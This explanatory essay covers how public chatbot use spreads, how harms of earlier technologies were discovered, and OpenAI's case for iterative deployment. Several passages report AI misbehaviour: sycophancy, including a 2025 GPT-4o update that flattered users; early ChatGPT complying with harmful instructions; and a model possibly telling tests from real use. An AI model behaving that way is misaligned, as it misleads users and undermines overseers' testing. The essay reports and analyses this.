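# How public use of AI chatbots shapes awareness of AI's risks and the discovery of its failures

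## What is public exposure to AI, and how widespread is it?

Public exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the contact that ordinary people, as opposed to researchers and engineers, have with AI systems. Much of it now comes through consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which anyone with a phone or a browser can open, usually for free. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. This training allows it to answer questions, draft letters and correct computer code, but it can also produce fluent statements that are false, because likely text is not always true.

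### The release of ChatGPT

Before the end of 2022, few people outside the technology industry had used a strong language model. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had offered earlier models such as GPT-3 mainly to programmers, who built them into their own products. Among its competitors, the AI laboratory DeepMind had decided against releasing its chatbot Sparrow for security reasons, and Google still had its own system, LaMDA, in a test environment, according to The Decoder's news report from the time of ChatGPT's launch, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

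On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public as a free research preview. The underlying model belonged to a series that had finished training early that year, so much of what was new was the dialogue format and the public access. According to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from the model by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model that scores answers, and adjusted ChatGPT to earn high scores. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, pushes a model towards what trainers prefer, which is not always what is true. OpenAI acknowledged that the training had no "source of truth" and that a more cautious model would decline questions it could answer correctly.

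OpenAI released ChatGPT with a list of known faults. The chatbot sometimes wrote plausible answers that were false or made no sense, and it sometimes complied with harmful instructions. It could fail a question but answer it when it was reworded, and it guessed at the meaning of ambiguous requests. To find other faults, OpenAI asked users to flag bad answers through the interface, especially harmful output that could occur in ordinary use. It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its services. The company described the release as a step in "iterative deployment", which means releasing successively stronger models to the public so that developers and society can learn from each one.

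OpenAI does not seem to have expected ChatGPT to attract so many users. According to an account that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quotes, many employees not directly involved in the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. Others bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

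### The basic terms

Exposure to AI can be direct or second-hand. Direct exposure means using an AI system oneself, as when a student asks Gemini to explain a theorem. Second-hand exposure means seeing or hearing what AI systems do without using one, as when a commuter reads a newspaper story about a chatbot's dangerous advice.

Risk awareness is knowing that a system can cause a given harm, as when a librarian knows that ChatGPT can make up a book title. Worry is a feeling about AI in general, and a person can have either without the other. Someone can be uneasy about "where all this is going" and be unable to name a single fault of the chatbot on their phone. A programmer who checks every line a chatbot writes, because some of the lines are wrong, may be perfectly calm about AI.

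A failure is behaviour of a deployed system that its developer did not intend or that harms someone, for example a chatbot recommending twice the safe dose of a drug. The "or" matters, since a product can work just as its developer planned and still hurt the person using it. A failure mode is a type of failure that recurs. The best known is hallucination, a confident statement by a model that is false or invented, and OpenAI included a specimen in the launch announcement. When a user asked InstructGPT, an older model, about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, it replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. (ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506.)

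Red teaming is deliberately testing a system for harmful or faulty behaviour. For example, a developer might hire a chemist to spend a week trying to extract a recipe for nerve gas from the system. An ordinary user who stumbles on a false answer while planning a holiday is not red teaming, although both may report something the developer did not know.

### How many people use chatbots

The best series of figures on chatbot use comes from the United States. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 44% use ChatGPT (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Its earlier surveys found 18% in July 2023, 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. The share using any chatbot rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Now 24% of adults use one daily, and 4% describe their use as almost constant.

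Pew changed its wording in 2026, so the latest rise in both series should be interpreted with care. Until then, it asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" only of people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT, and counted everyone else as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone which chatbots they "ever use", listing ChatGPT among several. The question about chatbots in general changed in the same way. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up would have said yes to the old question but should say no to the new one. The new wording should therefore lower the count, so it is unlikely to explain the rise, though the list of brand names may have reminded a few people of chatbots they use. Sampling error, ±1.6 percentage points for the full sample, is far too small to explain the rise.

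Chatbot use varies widely by age and income. Among adults under 30, 66% use a chatbot, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The figure is 66% in upper-income households and 41% in lower-income ones. Men and women are now almost equally likely to use one (50% and 47%), but men are more likely to use one daily.

About half of American adults do not use chatbots, but most non-users have heard of them. Gottfried and colleagues report that 87% of adults have heard at least a little about chatbots, up from 72% in August 2024, so roughly 38% of adults know of chatbots but do not use them. Many of these people have views on what can go wrong. When non-users were asked for the major reasons they stay away, 60% cited lack of interest, 54% concern about their personal information, and 45% distrust of the answers. Some may have tried a chatbot and stopped using it. The others must have formed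 their opinions from what they read or heard, or from AI in some other product.

Search engines are one such product. Six in ten adults say they read the AI summaries that now appear above search results, a larger share than use any chatbot, and another 10% are not sure whether they do. Reading these summaries is close to direct use because the reader typed the query, but the reader may not have chosen to consult an AI or noticed doing so. Someone who mistakes a false sentence in a summary for a quotation from a website will not attribute the error to AI.

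Worldwide figures come mostly from OpenAI's own counts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al.), a working paper by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming, estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users. OpenAI reached 900 million in late February 2026 and announced on 31 July that it had passed one billion, as CTV News reported. The latest figure is 1.2 billion a week, from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September.

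These figures count accounts and browsers more than people. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a footnote in the 2025 working paper says that OpenAI counts each login separately and identifies logged-out visitors by their browser cookies. Someone can therefore be counted twice if they have two accounts, or if they use both a phone and a laptop without logging in. Nobody outside the company can tell how large the excess is. Even a large correction for double counting would leave many hundreds of millions of people, and the total excludes anyone who uses only Gemini, Grok or another rival.

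Deming and the other researchers found that people in middle-income countries, such as South Korea and Chile, were taking up ChatGPT faster than people in the wealthiest countries, the Harvard Gazette (2025) reported. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, but fast growth from a small base does not show that use there is common. The researchers also used first names to track gender. Roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names in early 2023, but by July 2025 slightly more than half had typically female names. Users now resemble the general population much more closely than the early enthusiasts did, which matters for the discovery of failures because different people ask different things.

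### What people use them for

People can only encounter the failures that arise in their own use of a chatbot. Someone who only asks for poems won't learn whether it makes mistakes about drug interactions. Pew's breakdown of uses therefore roughly indicates where the public is likely to find faults.

| Use | Share of all US adults | Share of chatbot users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
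| Tasks at work (employed adults only) | 38% | 63% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

Search, the most common use of chatbots, exposes people to hallucinations that they struggle to recognise, since they usually ask because they do not know the answer. Programmers can spot errors more easily because wrong code often fails when it runs. Medical advice is also hard to check, and errors in it are much more serious. One adult in five now seeks such advice from a chatbot.

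Using chatbots for emotional support can expose people to a different failure, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Users have trouble noticing it because agreement is pleasant. One in ten adults uses chatbots for emotional support, and Gottfried and colleagues found that the share among adults under 30 is one in five. Four percent of American adults, or roughly ten million people, use them for companionship.

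OpenAI's records add to Pew's surveys of how many people ever do these things by showing how often they do them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2025 working paper, draws on 1.5 million conversations, which software sorted without any researcher reading them. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice. Another 40% gave the model a task, such as drafting a text or planning something, and the remaining 11% were personal reflection, exploration or play. About 70% of use was unrelated to work, so most messages come from people on their own time, with no employer or colleague to check the answer.

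The sample excludes users who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, anyone without a login, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These gaps matter particularly for studying failures, because they leave out teenagers and some of the people who had tested the system's limits most aggressively.

People also use chatbots for more kinds of task over time. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, an OpenAI company post, reports that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had by then tried roughly twice as many kinds of task. Each new kind of task may reveal a fault that earlier ones did not. Free access, which OpenAI now supports with advertising, lets people try new tasks at almost no cost.

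Exposure on this scale raises two separate questions. The first is whether it informs people about risk, so that someone who has used a chatbot, or heard about one, knows better what it can get wrong and what harm it can do. The second is whether it uncovers failures that developers had missed, early enough for someone to act on them. Either can happen without the other. A few users can report a fault that the developer repairs before other users hear of it, and a whole population can know that chatbots make things up while nobody reports new cases. General attitudes toward AI do not answer either question. More Americans in Pew's survey expect AI to harm society than to benefit it, but a person can be worried without knowing of any failure.

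## How does AI's arrival differ from that of technologies that began rare or expensive?

ChatGPT reached the general public before most companies and governments had found a use for it. In April 2025, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy called this a reversal of the usual order in his essay *Power to the people*. He wrote that powerful technologies, such as electricity, cryptography, computers, flight, the internet and GPS, typically start in governments or armies, then spread to corporations and reach individuals last. That order seems natural because new technologies are usually scarce, expensive and hard for non-experts to operate. Language models, by contrast, were cheap or free, ran in any browser and answered in the user's own language.

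Karpathy also explained why organisations gained less. A chatbot has near-expert knowledge of many subjects, but it is shallow and makes mistakes. A company already employs lawyers, engineers and analysts, so a chatbot only makes them somewhat faster, whereas a person with one specialism at most can now draft a contract or build an app. Organisations also change slowly and have to deal with old software, security rules and legal liability. A bank can have its compliance staff test a language model before customers see it, but someone asking the same model about a rash has nobody to check it for them. If Karpathy is right, the people with the least protection were the first to encounter the technology's faults.

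### How fast generative AI spread

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) provides the best evidence on how quickly people adopted AI compared with earlier technologies. In 1984 the US Census Bureau began asking Americans whether they used a computer at work and at home. The paper's survey asked more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 closely matching questions about generative AI (AI that creates text, images, audio or video on request). The paper measures time from each technology's first mass-market product, using the IBM PC in August 1981 for personal computers, the opening to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and the release of ChatGPT for generative AI.

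Two years after ChatGPT's release, 39% of working-age adults used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the PC about 20% after three. Economists estimate in a St. Louis Fed blog post, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), that the internet needed about five years to reach 40% and the PC about twelve. They later raised their 39% figure for late 2024 to 45% in the 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, reached 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%.

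The split between work and home use supports Karpathy's claim more directly. Three years after the IBM PC appeared, 25% of workers used a computer for their job, but only 5% of adults used one at home. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, Bick and colleagues found 27% using generative AI for work and 34% using it outside work. Most early computer users therefore used a machine their employer had chosen. More working women than men used one in 1984, because secretaries and other office staff were among the first to get them.

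These comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues say they chose theirs partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular home computers went on sale, would make the PC's rise look even slower. But if we count from 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to programmers, generative AI has spread only a little faster than the internet did, though GPT-3 was hardly a mass-market product.

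Price also explains much of the difference. A PC was expensive, and going online required a modem and a subscription, but people can try a chatbot for free on a phone they already own. Bick and colleagues point out that equal adoption need not mean equal benefit, and it does not mean equal use either. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, nearly 90% of users use generative AI every week, but only about a quarter use it every day.

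Firms seem to lag behind their own staff in using AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reported that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The two figures are not directly comparable, since most firms are small and a minority of them can employ most workers. But part of the gap is probably employees using chatbots that their employers never officially adopted. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the head of the online storage company Box, who saw the same thing in the early 2010s, when office workers signed up for web tools without telling the IT department.

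### Five earlier technologies

Technologies have reached the public by several routes, and the route affected who noticed harm and whether anyone added up the cases.

| Technology | Who had it first | Who saw the failures | How long harm took to show | Who collected the reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | The US government, in secret | Survivors of the bombings and their doctors | Days to weeks for radiation sickness, years for leukaemia | A US commission working with Japanese health officials, from 1948 |
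| Computers | Armies, government offices, universities and large firms | Operators and programmers | Usually seconds to days | Manufacturers and customers' user groups |
| Cars | Wealthy private buyers, then millions of households | Drivers, passengers and pedestrians | No time at all in a crash | Police, insurers and safety groups, long before federal regulators |
| X-rays and radium | Scientists, doctors, showmen and anyone else who could pay | Operators, patients and factory workers | Weeks for burns, about four years for skin cancer, decades for some other cancers | Journals and newspapers, later professional committees |
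| Medicines (thalidomide) | Patients, after limited testing | Parents and doctors | Months in each pregnancy, about four years before doctors found the cause | Individual doctors, then national reporting schemes |

Nuclear technology fits the top-down pattern best. The US government built the atomic bomb in secret, and most people learned of its existence when it destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. According to *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995), blast and heat caused most of the roughly 180,000 deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but several thousand survivors of the explosions soon died of radiation sickness.

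Finding the slower effects of radiation took an institution. In November 1946, President Truman approved a commission to study survivors of the atomic bombings, and by 1952 its surveys had produced conclusive evidence that the radiation had increased the risk of leukaemia. Two years later, its programme of regular check-ups was close to collapse because the examinations found little and fewer survivors were coming. Then an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout around the globe. Governments wanted to know how small doses affect people, but expert committees in Britain and the United States could not quantify the risk. The commission switched to tracking deaths among some 100,000 residents of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, both exposed and unexposed, and this study became the main source of knowledge about radiation's long-term effects.

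Meanwhile, the public had for years regarded a different harm, inherited genetic damage, as the chief danger of fallout. After forty years of observation, researchers had found no statistically significant effect on the survivors' children, and cancer had become the main worry.

Computers also began in institutions. The US Army paid for ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate artillery tables, and for about three decades large organisations owned nearly all computers. Trained operators saw most of the faults and noticed them quickly, because a program crashed or printed nonsense. They told the manufacturer or compared notes in user groups such as SHARE, which IBM customers founded in 1955. Ordinary people encountered computers indirectly, for example when they received a wrong electricity bill.

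Reporting problems to the manufacturer could fail badly when customers did not know of one another. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer told one hospital that it knew of no similar accident, although other hospitals had already reported suspected overdoses.

Cars were sold to private buyers from the start, first to wealthy enthusiasts and then, after Ford launched the cheap Model T in 1908, to millions of households. Crashes were frequent and public, and police, insurers and newspapers recorded them. The deaths were well known, but people disagreed about the cause. For decades carmakers and many safety campaigners concentrated on careless drivers and paid much less attention to steering columns that impaled drivers in collisions. Congress didn't provide for federal safety standards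 until 1966, a year after Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. By then about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year.

The thalidomide disaster showed how long a drug can go on causing harm when nobody collects reports of its side effects. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 and promoted it as exceptionally safe. Many pregnant women took it for sleeplessness or nausea. The drug harms an embryo during a few weeks of early pregnancy, and the damage, often shortened or missing limbs, is obvious at birth. Yet the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz did not trace the cases to the drug and warn the company until November 1961. The usual estimate is that about 10,000 children were affected worldwide. A single doctor might have seen one or two of these births and had no office to report them to. In 1964 Britain set up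 the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects to the authorities.

### X-rays, the closest precedent

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895 and published the finding within weeks. *In the Name of Science* (Herzig, 2001) reports that no regulation then restricted the equipment, and anyone with the means could buy it. Buyers included doctors, electricians and photographers. *The underestimated role of pioneering women in radiation oncology* describes another buyer, Elizabeth Fleischmann, a San Francisco bookkeeper who attended a public lecture on the rays in 1896 and bought a machine with her father's help. She became one of the best-known radiographers in the country and died of cancer in 1905, after a series of amputations.

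X-rays began injuring people almost at once. Within three months, Doll reports, one experimenter had caused a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through someone's head. In the summer of 1896 a Columbia student named Herbert Hawks demonstrated a powerful X-ray machine in a New York department store for two to three hours at a time, and had to stop after four days. Two weeks later the skin fell off his hands. By the end of that year, according to Herzig, X-ray burns were front-page news in most of the leading electrical, medical and scientific periodicals.

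Newspaper readers took the danger of X-rays more seriously than some doctors did. In February 1898 a Denver doctor named Stover complained in *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis Originating from Exposure to the Roentgen Rays* that public fear was hampering surgeons. Stover blamed a lurid New York story about a young woman who had lost the hair on one side of her head, and local reports of an operator with burned hands. Stover maintained that there was no danger with good equipment, and offered as proof personal experience of about thirty fifteen-minute sessions with the tube a couple of inches from the chest and no ill effects.

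Stover was partly right, since long exposures at close range did cause many of the burns. But the readers had correctly learned second-hand that an X-ray machine could injure them, while the doctor took false comfort from direct use, because thirty harmless sessions are poor evidence about a cancer that takes years to appear.

Experts also disagreed about what caused the burns, variously suspecting electric discharge, ozone, ultraviolet light and platinum particles from the tube. In *Burning by Röntgen Rays*, a letter of May 1898, Rollins insisted that the rays could not burn anyone, citing an experiment in which a tube that gave off no X-rays had still produced severe burns. Robert Kienböck's experiments on rats settled the question in 1900, and Rollins confirmed them the following year. Users had noticed the harm within months, but researchers took more than four years to identify its cause.

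Organised reporting followed public pressure. In April 1898 the Röntgen Society, a British group that strongly supported X-rays, decided to appoint a committee to collect information on alleged injuries, which Herzig attributes to public apprehension. American patients began suing for damages between 1900 and 1902. Formal protection standards took much longer. A British committee whose aims included collecting data first met in May 1921, according to *X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee* (1921), a notice in the medical press.

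Radium had an even friendlier reception. Much of the public believed it was good for them, and companies advertised radon generators for their health benefits, as *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* recounts. The first clear warning came from a New Jersey factory where young women painted dials with luminous radium paint. A 1925 report described twelve workers with persistent jaw infections, some of whom also had marked anaemia. Four of the twelve had died. By 1931, occupational disease had killed 18 of some 800 women, five of them through bone cancer. Doctors could link the illnesses to the work fairly quickly because the victims had all worked in one place and bone cancer is very rare.

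### Which harms wide use brings to light

Radiation caused both burns and leukaemia, but the burns were easier to link to it. They appeared within days or weeks, on many operators, at the spot where the rays had struck. Leukaemia appeared years later, in a few people, and looked the same as leukaemia from any other cause. Doctors published suspicious cases from 1911 onwards, but reviewers in 1934 still could not decide whether radiation was to blame. In 1944 a researcher named March compared death notices and found that leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of deaths among 173 American radiologists, against 0.44% among more than 50,000 other physicians.

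This was about eight deaths, where the ordinary rate would have produced fewer than one. A doctor treating any one of the eight had no reason to suspect X-rays. The excess became visible only when someone collected the radiologists' deaths and compared them with those in another group, nearly half a century after X-rays came into use. Even then, March stopped short of saying that radiation was the cause.

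A slow harm is easier to trace if the same cause also produces a quick one. In Mackenzie, *Breast Cancer Following Multiple Fluoroscopies*, the patient whose case first raised suspicion about X-rays had undergone more than 200 X-ray examinations during treatment for tuberculosis 15 years earlier. She also had visible radiation damage to the skin of her breasts, which set her case apart from other breast cancers and pointed to the cause.

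Medicines pose the same problem whenever the side effect is a common illness. Tens of millions of people took the arthritis drug Vioxx between 1999 and 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so no individual case looked suspicious. Merck withdrew the drug after a controlled trial showed the increased risk. Thalidomide's harm was easier to notice because the limb defects it caused were so unusual that a doctor who saw several would look for an explanation.

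Mass use is therefore good at exposing harms that are quick, frequent and traceable, and much worse at exposing slow or rare ones. Quick and frequent harms aren't always traceable. Car crashes were both, and people still argued for decades about whether the vehicle or the driver was at fault. An invented court case in a chatbot's answer meets all three conditions if the reader looks it up. If someone lets a chatbot do all their writing and gradually loses skill, that harm meets none of them, and detecting it would take something like March's comparison.

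### How far Karpathy's claim holds

Karpathy's claim oversimplifies the history of technology. Cars, X-rays and many medicines reached private individuals without armies using them first. Electricity, one of his own examples, fits badly, since Edison's company was selling electric light to customers in Manhattan by 1882. And laboratories and programmers had language models before the public did.

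X-rays are only a partial counterexample, because few people could afford the apparatus. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) estimates that the number of people using X-rays in American medicine grew from about 300 to 600 between 1900 and 1903. Someone who took up the work in 1896 had a 10% to 25% chance of eventually dying from it, compared with 1% to 2% for those who started a few years later. A small group of enthusiasts suffered most of the harm that revealed the danger. With chatbots, hundreds of millions of people share the early risk, though each usually has much less at stake. They include teenagers and people in distress who never thought of themselves as experimenters.

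Karpathy's claim that everyone gets the same quality has held up less well. He wrote that "money can't buy better ChatGPT" and that Bill Gates used the same model as everybody else, but warned that things would change once money could buy something much better. OpenAI had already been selling a $200-a-month plan with a stronger model since December 2024, and the leading developers now hold back some of their most capable systems.

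The reversal also applies only to using AI. Developing a leading model takes computing power that few organisations can afford, and their staff decide how to train it, what it will refuse and when to replace it. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* summarises Karpathy's comparison of the present to the 1960s, when people used a terminal to reach a distant shared computer. The ACLU, the American civil liberties group, warns that whoever controls these models could filter what people learn, for instance by choosing which biases to correct.

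This lack of control limits what users can discover. Rollins could change the vacuum in an X-ray tube and see whether it still caused burns. A ChatGPT user can reword a question and compare the answers, but cannot inspect the training data or switch off part of the model to find out why it gave a false answer. Models that anyone can download are an exception for people with the skill and hardware to study them. Most people can notice and report a failure but must rely on the developer to explain and repair it.

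### The Collingridge dilemma

By the time people understand a technology's harms, they may depend on it too much to change it easily. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* states that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Collingridge and Educational Technology* (Croy, 1996) presents this as a formal dilemma: a technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late one, when change is expensive, and both have bad consequences.

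A technology is hard to change at a late stage because other technologies and habits have come to depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. By 1966, for example, Americans had built suburbs, motorways and shopping centres around the car. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out that the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power that are each open to question. They note that Collingridge was vague about what counts as early or late and did not regard the dilemma as inescapable. His own remedy was to favour technologies that people can still correct or reverse later. Liebert and Schmidt object that this remedy, taken strictly, could rule out new technologies altogether.

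Early mass release changes both sides of the dilemma. Developers learn about problems sooner, because millions of people try things they never thought of. The product also becomes entrenched sooner, because the same people start to rely on it for schoolwork, their jobs and companionship. Chatbots are easier to correct than cars were, though, because a developer can change a model on its own servers for every user at once, while a carmaker has to recall vehicles one by one.

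That advantage helps only with faults someone has already recognised. Skin cancer began to appear in X-ray workers about four years after Röntgen's discovery. After ChatGPT's launch, it took less time than that for more than 60% of working-age Americans to start using generative AI. A harm with a similar delay could therefore become widespread before the first cases appeared.

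## Why do developers say early public release makes AI safer?

Some harms take years to appear, which gives developers a reason to keep a new model in the laboratory for as long as they can. OpenAI did something like that in 2019, but within a few years it was arguing that releasing models early and step by step is a way to make AI safer.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared malicious uses of the full model. EFF, an American digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

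In May OpenAI moved to what it called a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and checking for abuse after each. The February version was 8% of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. A version about half the full size followed in August, along with a report on the release so far. OpenAI reported finding no malicious use of the released versions, as the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts, although its research partners confirmed that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. It released the full version in November. Others had published larger models by then, and OpenAI said it was finishing the plan to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release.

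It is unclear whether GPT-2 was never a serious danger or whether its slow release helped prevent abuse. Either way, withholding the model delayed access to such a system by less than a year, because other groups could build their own.

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently, keeping the model on its own servers from June 2020 and letting selected developers send requests through an interface called an API. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) quoted the reasons it had given at the time: selling access would help pay for research, and the company could respond to misuse, which is much harder once people have downloaded a model. It dropped the API's waiting list after becoming more confident that it could detect misuse, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It then opened ChatGPT to everyone in November 2022.

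OpenAI's stated reasons for early release broadened over time. In 2022 it stressed what it had learned about misuse. In 2023 it added that society needed time to adjust, and by 2025 it defended early release with a general theory of how AI progresses. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum that iterative deployment had "driven much of our understanding of AI safety".

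### The argument as premises

OpenAI never set the argument out formally, but its statements from these years rest on four claims:

1. Laboratories cannot foresee every way in which a model will fail or people will misuse it.
2. Use reveals these harms while models are still weak enough for the damage to be limited.
3. People and institutions need time, and some first-hand experience, to adapt to AI.
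4. AI improves gradually enough for the lessons of one model to help make the next one safe.

The claim about adaptation could justify early release even if developers learned nothing from it. The other three claims depend on each other. Developers would not need users to find the harms if they could foresee them, and if AI improved in sudden leaps, users would be finding faults in systems that no longer mattered.

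### What laboratories fail to foresee

OpenAI's best evidence that laboratories miss risks before release is its experience with GPT-3. Before release, the company had worried mostly about political disinformation and, with the related programming model Codex, about malicious software. After release, it caught hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence campaigns had used long articles, but a pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations. The company also found that academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice.

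But these discoveries came from a limited release, so they support giving a model to some outsiders, though not necessarily to everyone. Defenders of public release can reply that selected developers are a narrow group, and that a failure occurring once in a million conversations will probably stay hidden until there have been millions of conversations. Ordinary users noticed that a 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic, which OpenAI's own tests had missed.

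Both points seem right, and together they favour widening access in steps. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) describes a gradual release to "a steadily broadening group of people". ChatGPT's launch fits this description poorly. Developers had used related models for more than two years, but OpenAI released the chatbot itself to the whole public at once.

### Low stakes for whom?

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, argues for learning from weaker systems. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company did not want society to have only one chance to get AGI right, and hoped people could work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

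Even when the stakes are low for society, they can be high for one person. A false answer about a drug dose can kill. If developers release a chatbot partly to find out what goes wrong, its users are test subjects, and most of them never agreed to that. They click through the terms of service, whereas volunteers in a drug trial know they are in a trial, an ethics committee has reviewed the plan, and doctors watch for side effects.

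OpenAI published ChatGPT's known faults at launch and warned new users that answers could be wrong. These warnings go some way towards consent for adults who read them, but less so for children. In April 2023 OpenAI required users to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, but was still "looking into verification options". The warnings do nothing for bystanders, such as a teacher whose pupils hand in machine-written essays or a person falsely accused of a crime in a chatbot's answer. OpenAI also wrote that April that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops, but a public release affects many people before anyone has asked them.

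Defenders of early release can reply that few consumer technologies have waited for bystanders' consent, and that people lose something when a developer withholds a useful product. A more important reply is that if stronger models are coming anyway, a delay may expose the same people to a worse first encounter. This depends on whether stronger models are in fact coming anyway. Even if they are, the argument justifies exposing people to some risk without settling who should bear it. A developer who accepts it could still begin with informed adult volunteers and compensate anyone who is hurt.

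### Time to adapt and the race to release

OpenAI argued in early 2023 that introducing AI gradually lets people and policymakers experience its benefits and downsides for themselves, and gives governments time to put regulation in place. In April it claimed that first-hand experience had already brought people into the discussion more effectively than would have been possible without it. This is plausible, since a legislator who has watched a chatbot make up a quotation can grasp the problem without a technical briefing.

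But a successful release can use up the time it was supposed to provide, because it spurs competitors. Mollman (2023) reported that by March 2023 other companies were racing to offer similar tools, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was warning that some developers would leave out safety limits OpenAI had put in. OpenAI itself had named "accelerating an unsafe race" as a possible downside of deployment.

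Competition can then weaken the first company's own precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for catastrophic risks and deciding on safeguards. Fortune (2025) described criticism of one line, in which OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The clause makes some sense for a single company, since holding back protects few people if an equally dangerous model is already available elsewhere. But if every developer adopted such a clause, they could all lower their safeguards to match those of the least careful one.

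ChatGPT probably led DeepMind and Google to release their products sooner, even if they would have done so eventually, but nobody can measure how much sooner. OpenAI's defenders can say that the race would have started without ChatGPT. Five groups copied GPT-2 within months, and DeepMind and Google both had working chatbots in 2022, though neither company had released its chatbot to the general public.

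### Christiano's argument about information

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, addressed the acceleration problem more directly than OpenAI did. Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that publishing what models can and cannot do reduces risk even if it attracts more investment to AI. He was defending the publication of test results, especially for agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps.

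Christiano saw several benefits in understanding what AI can do. For example, developers who underestimate a model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even careful developers can fail if they wrongly assume that a model cannot tell a test from real use. And governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do, so they will act late if they are unaware of its abilities.

Faster progress is the cost, and Christiano thought it smaller than many of his colleagues feared. Extra investment now uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise have made later, so later progress slows down. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of safety research will be worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers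 will be able to study the dangerous systems themselves. On these figures the trade breaks even:

1 day lost now = ½ day gained later × 2

Christiano expected time for policymaking to grow in value even more, which would make the trade favourable. He added that the people pushing AI forward already know what models can do, so publishing results mostly informs outsiders. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

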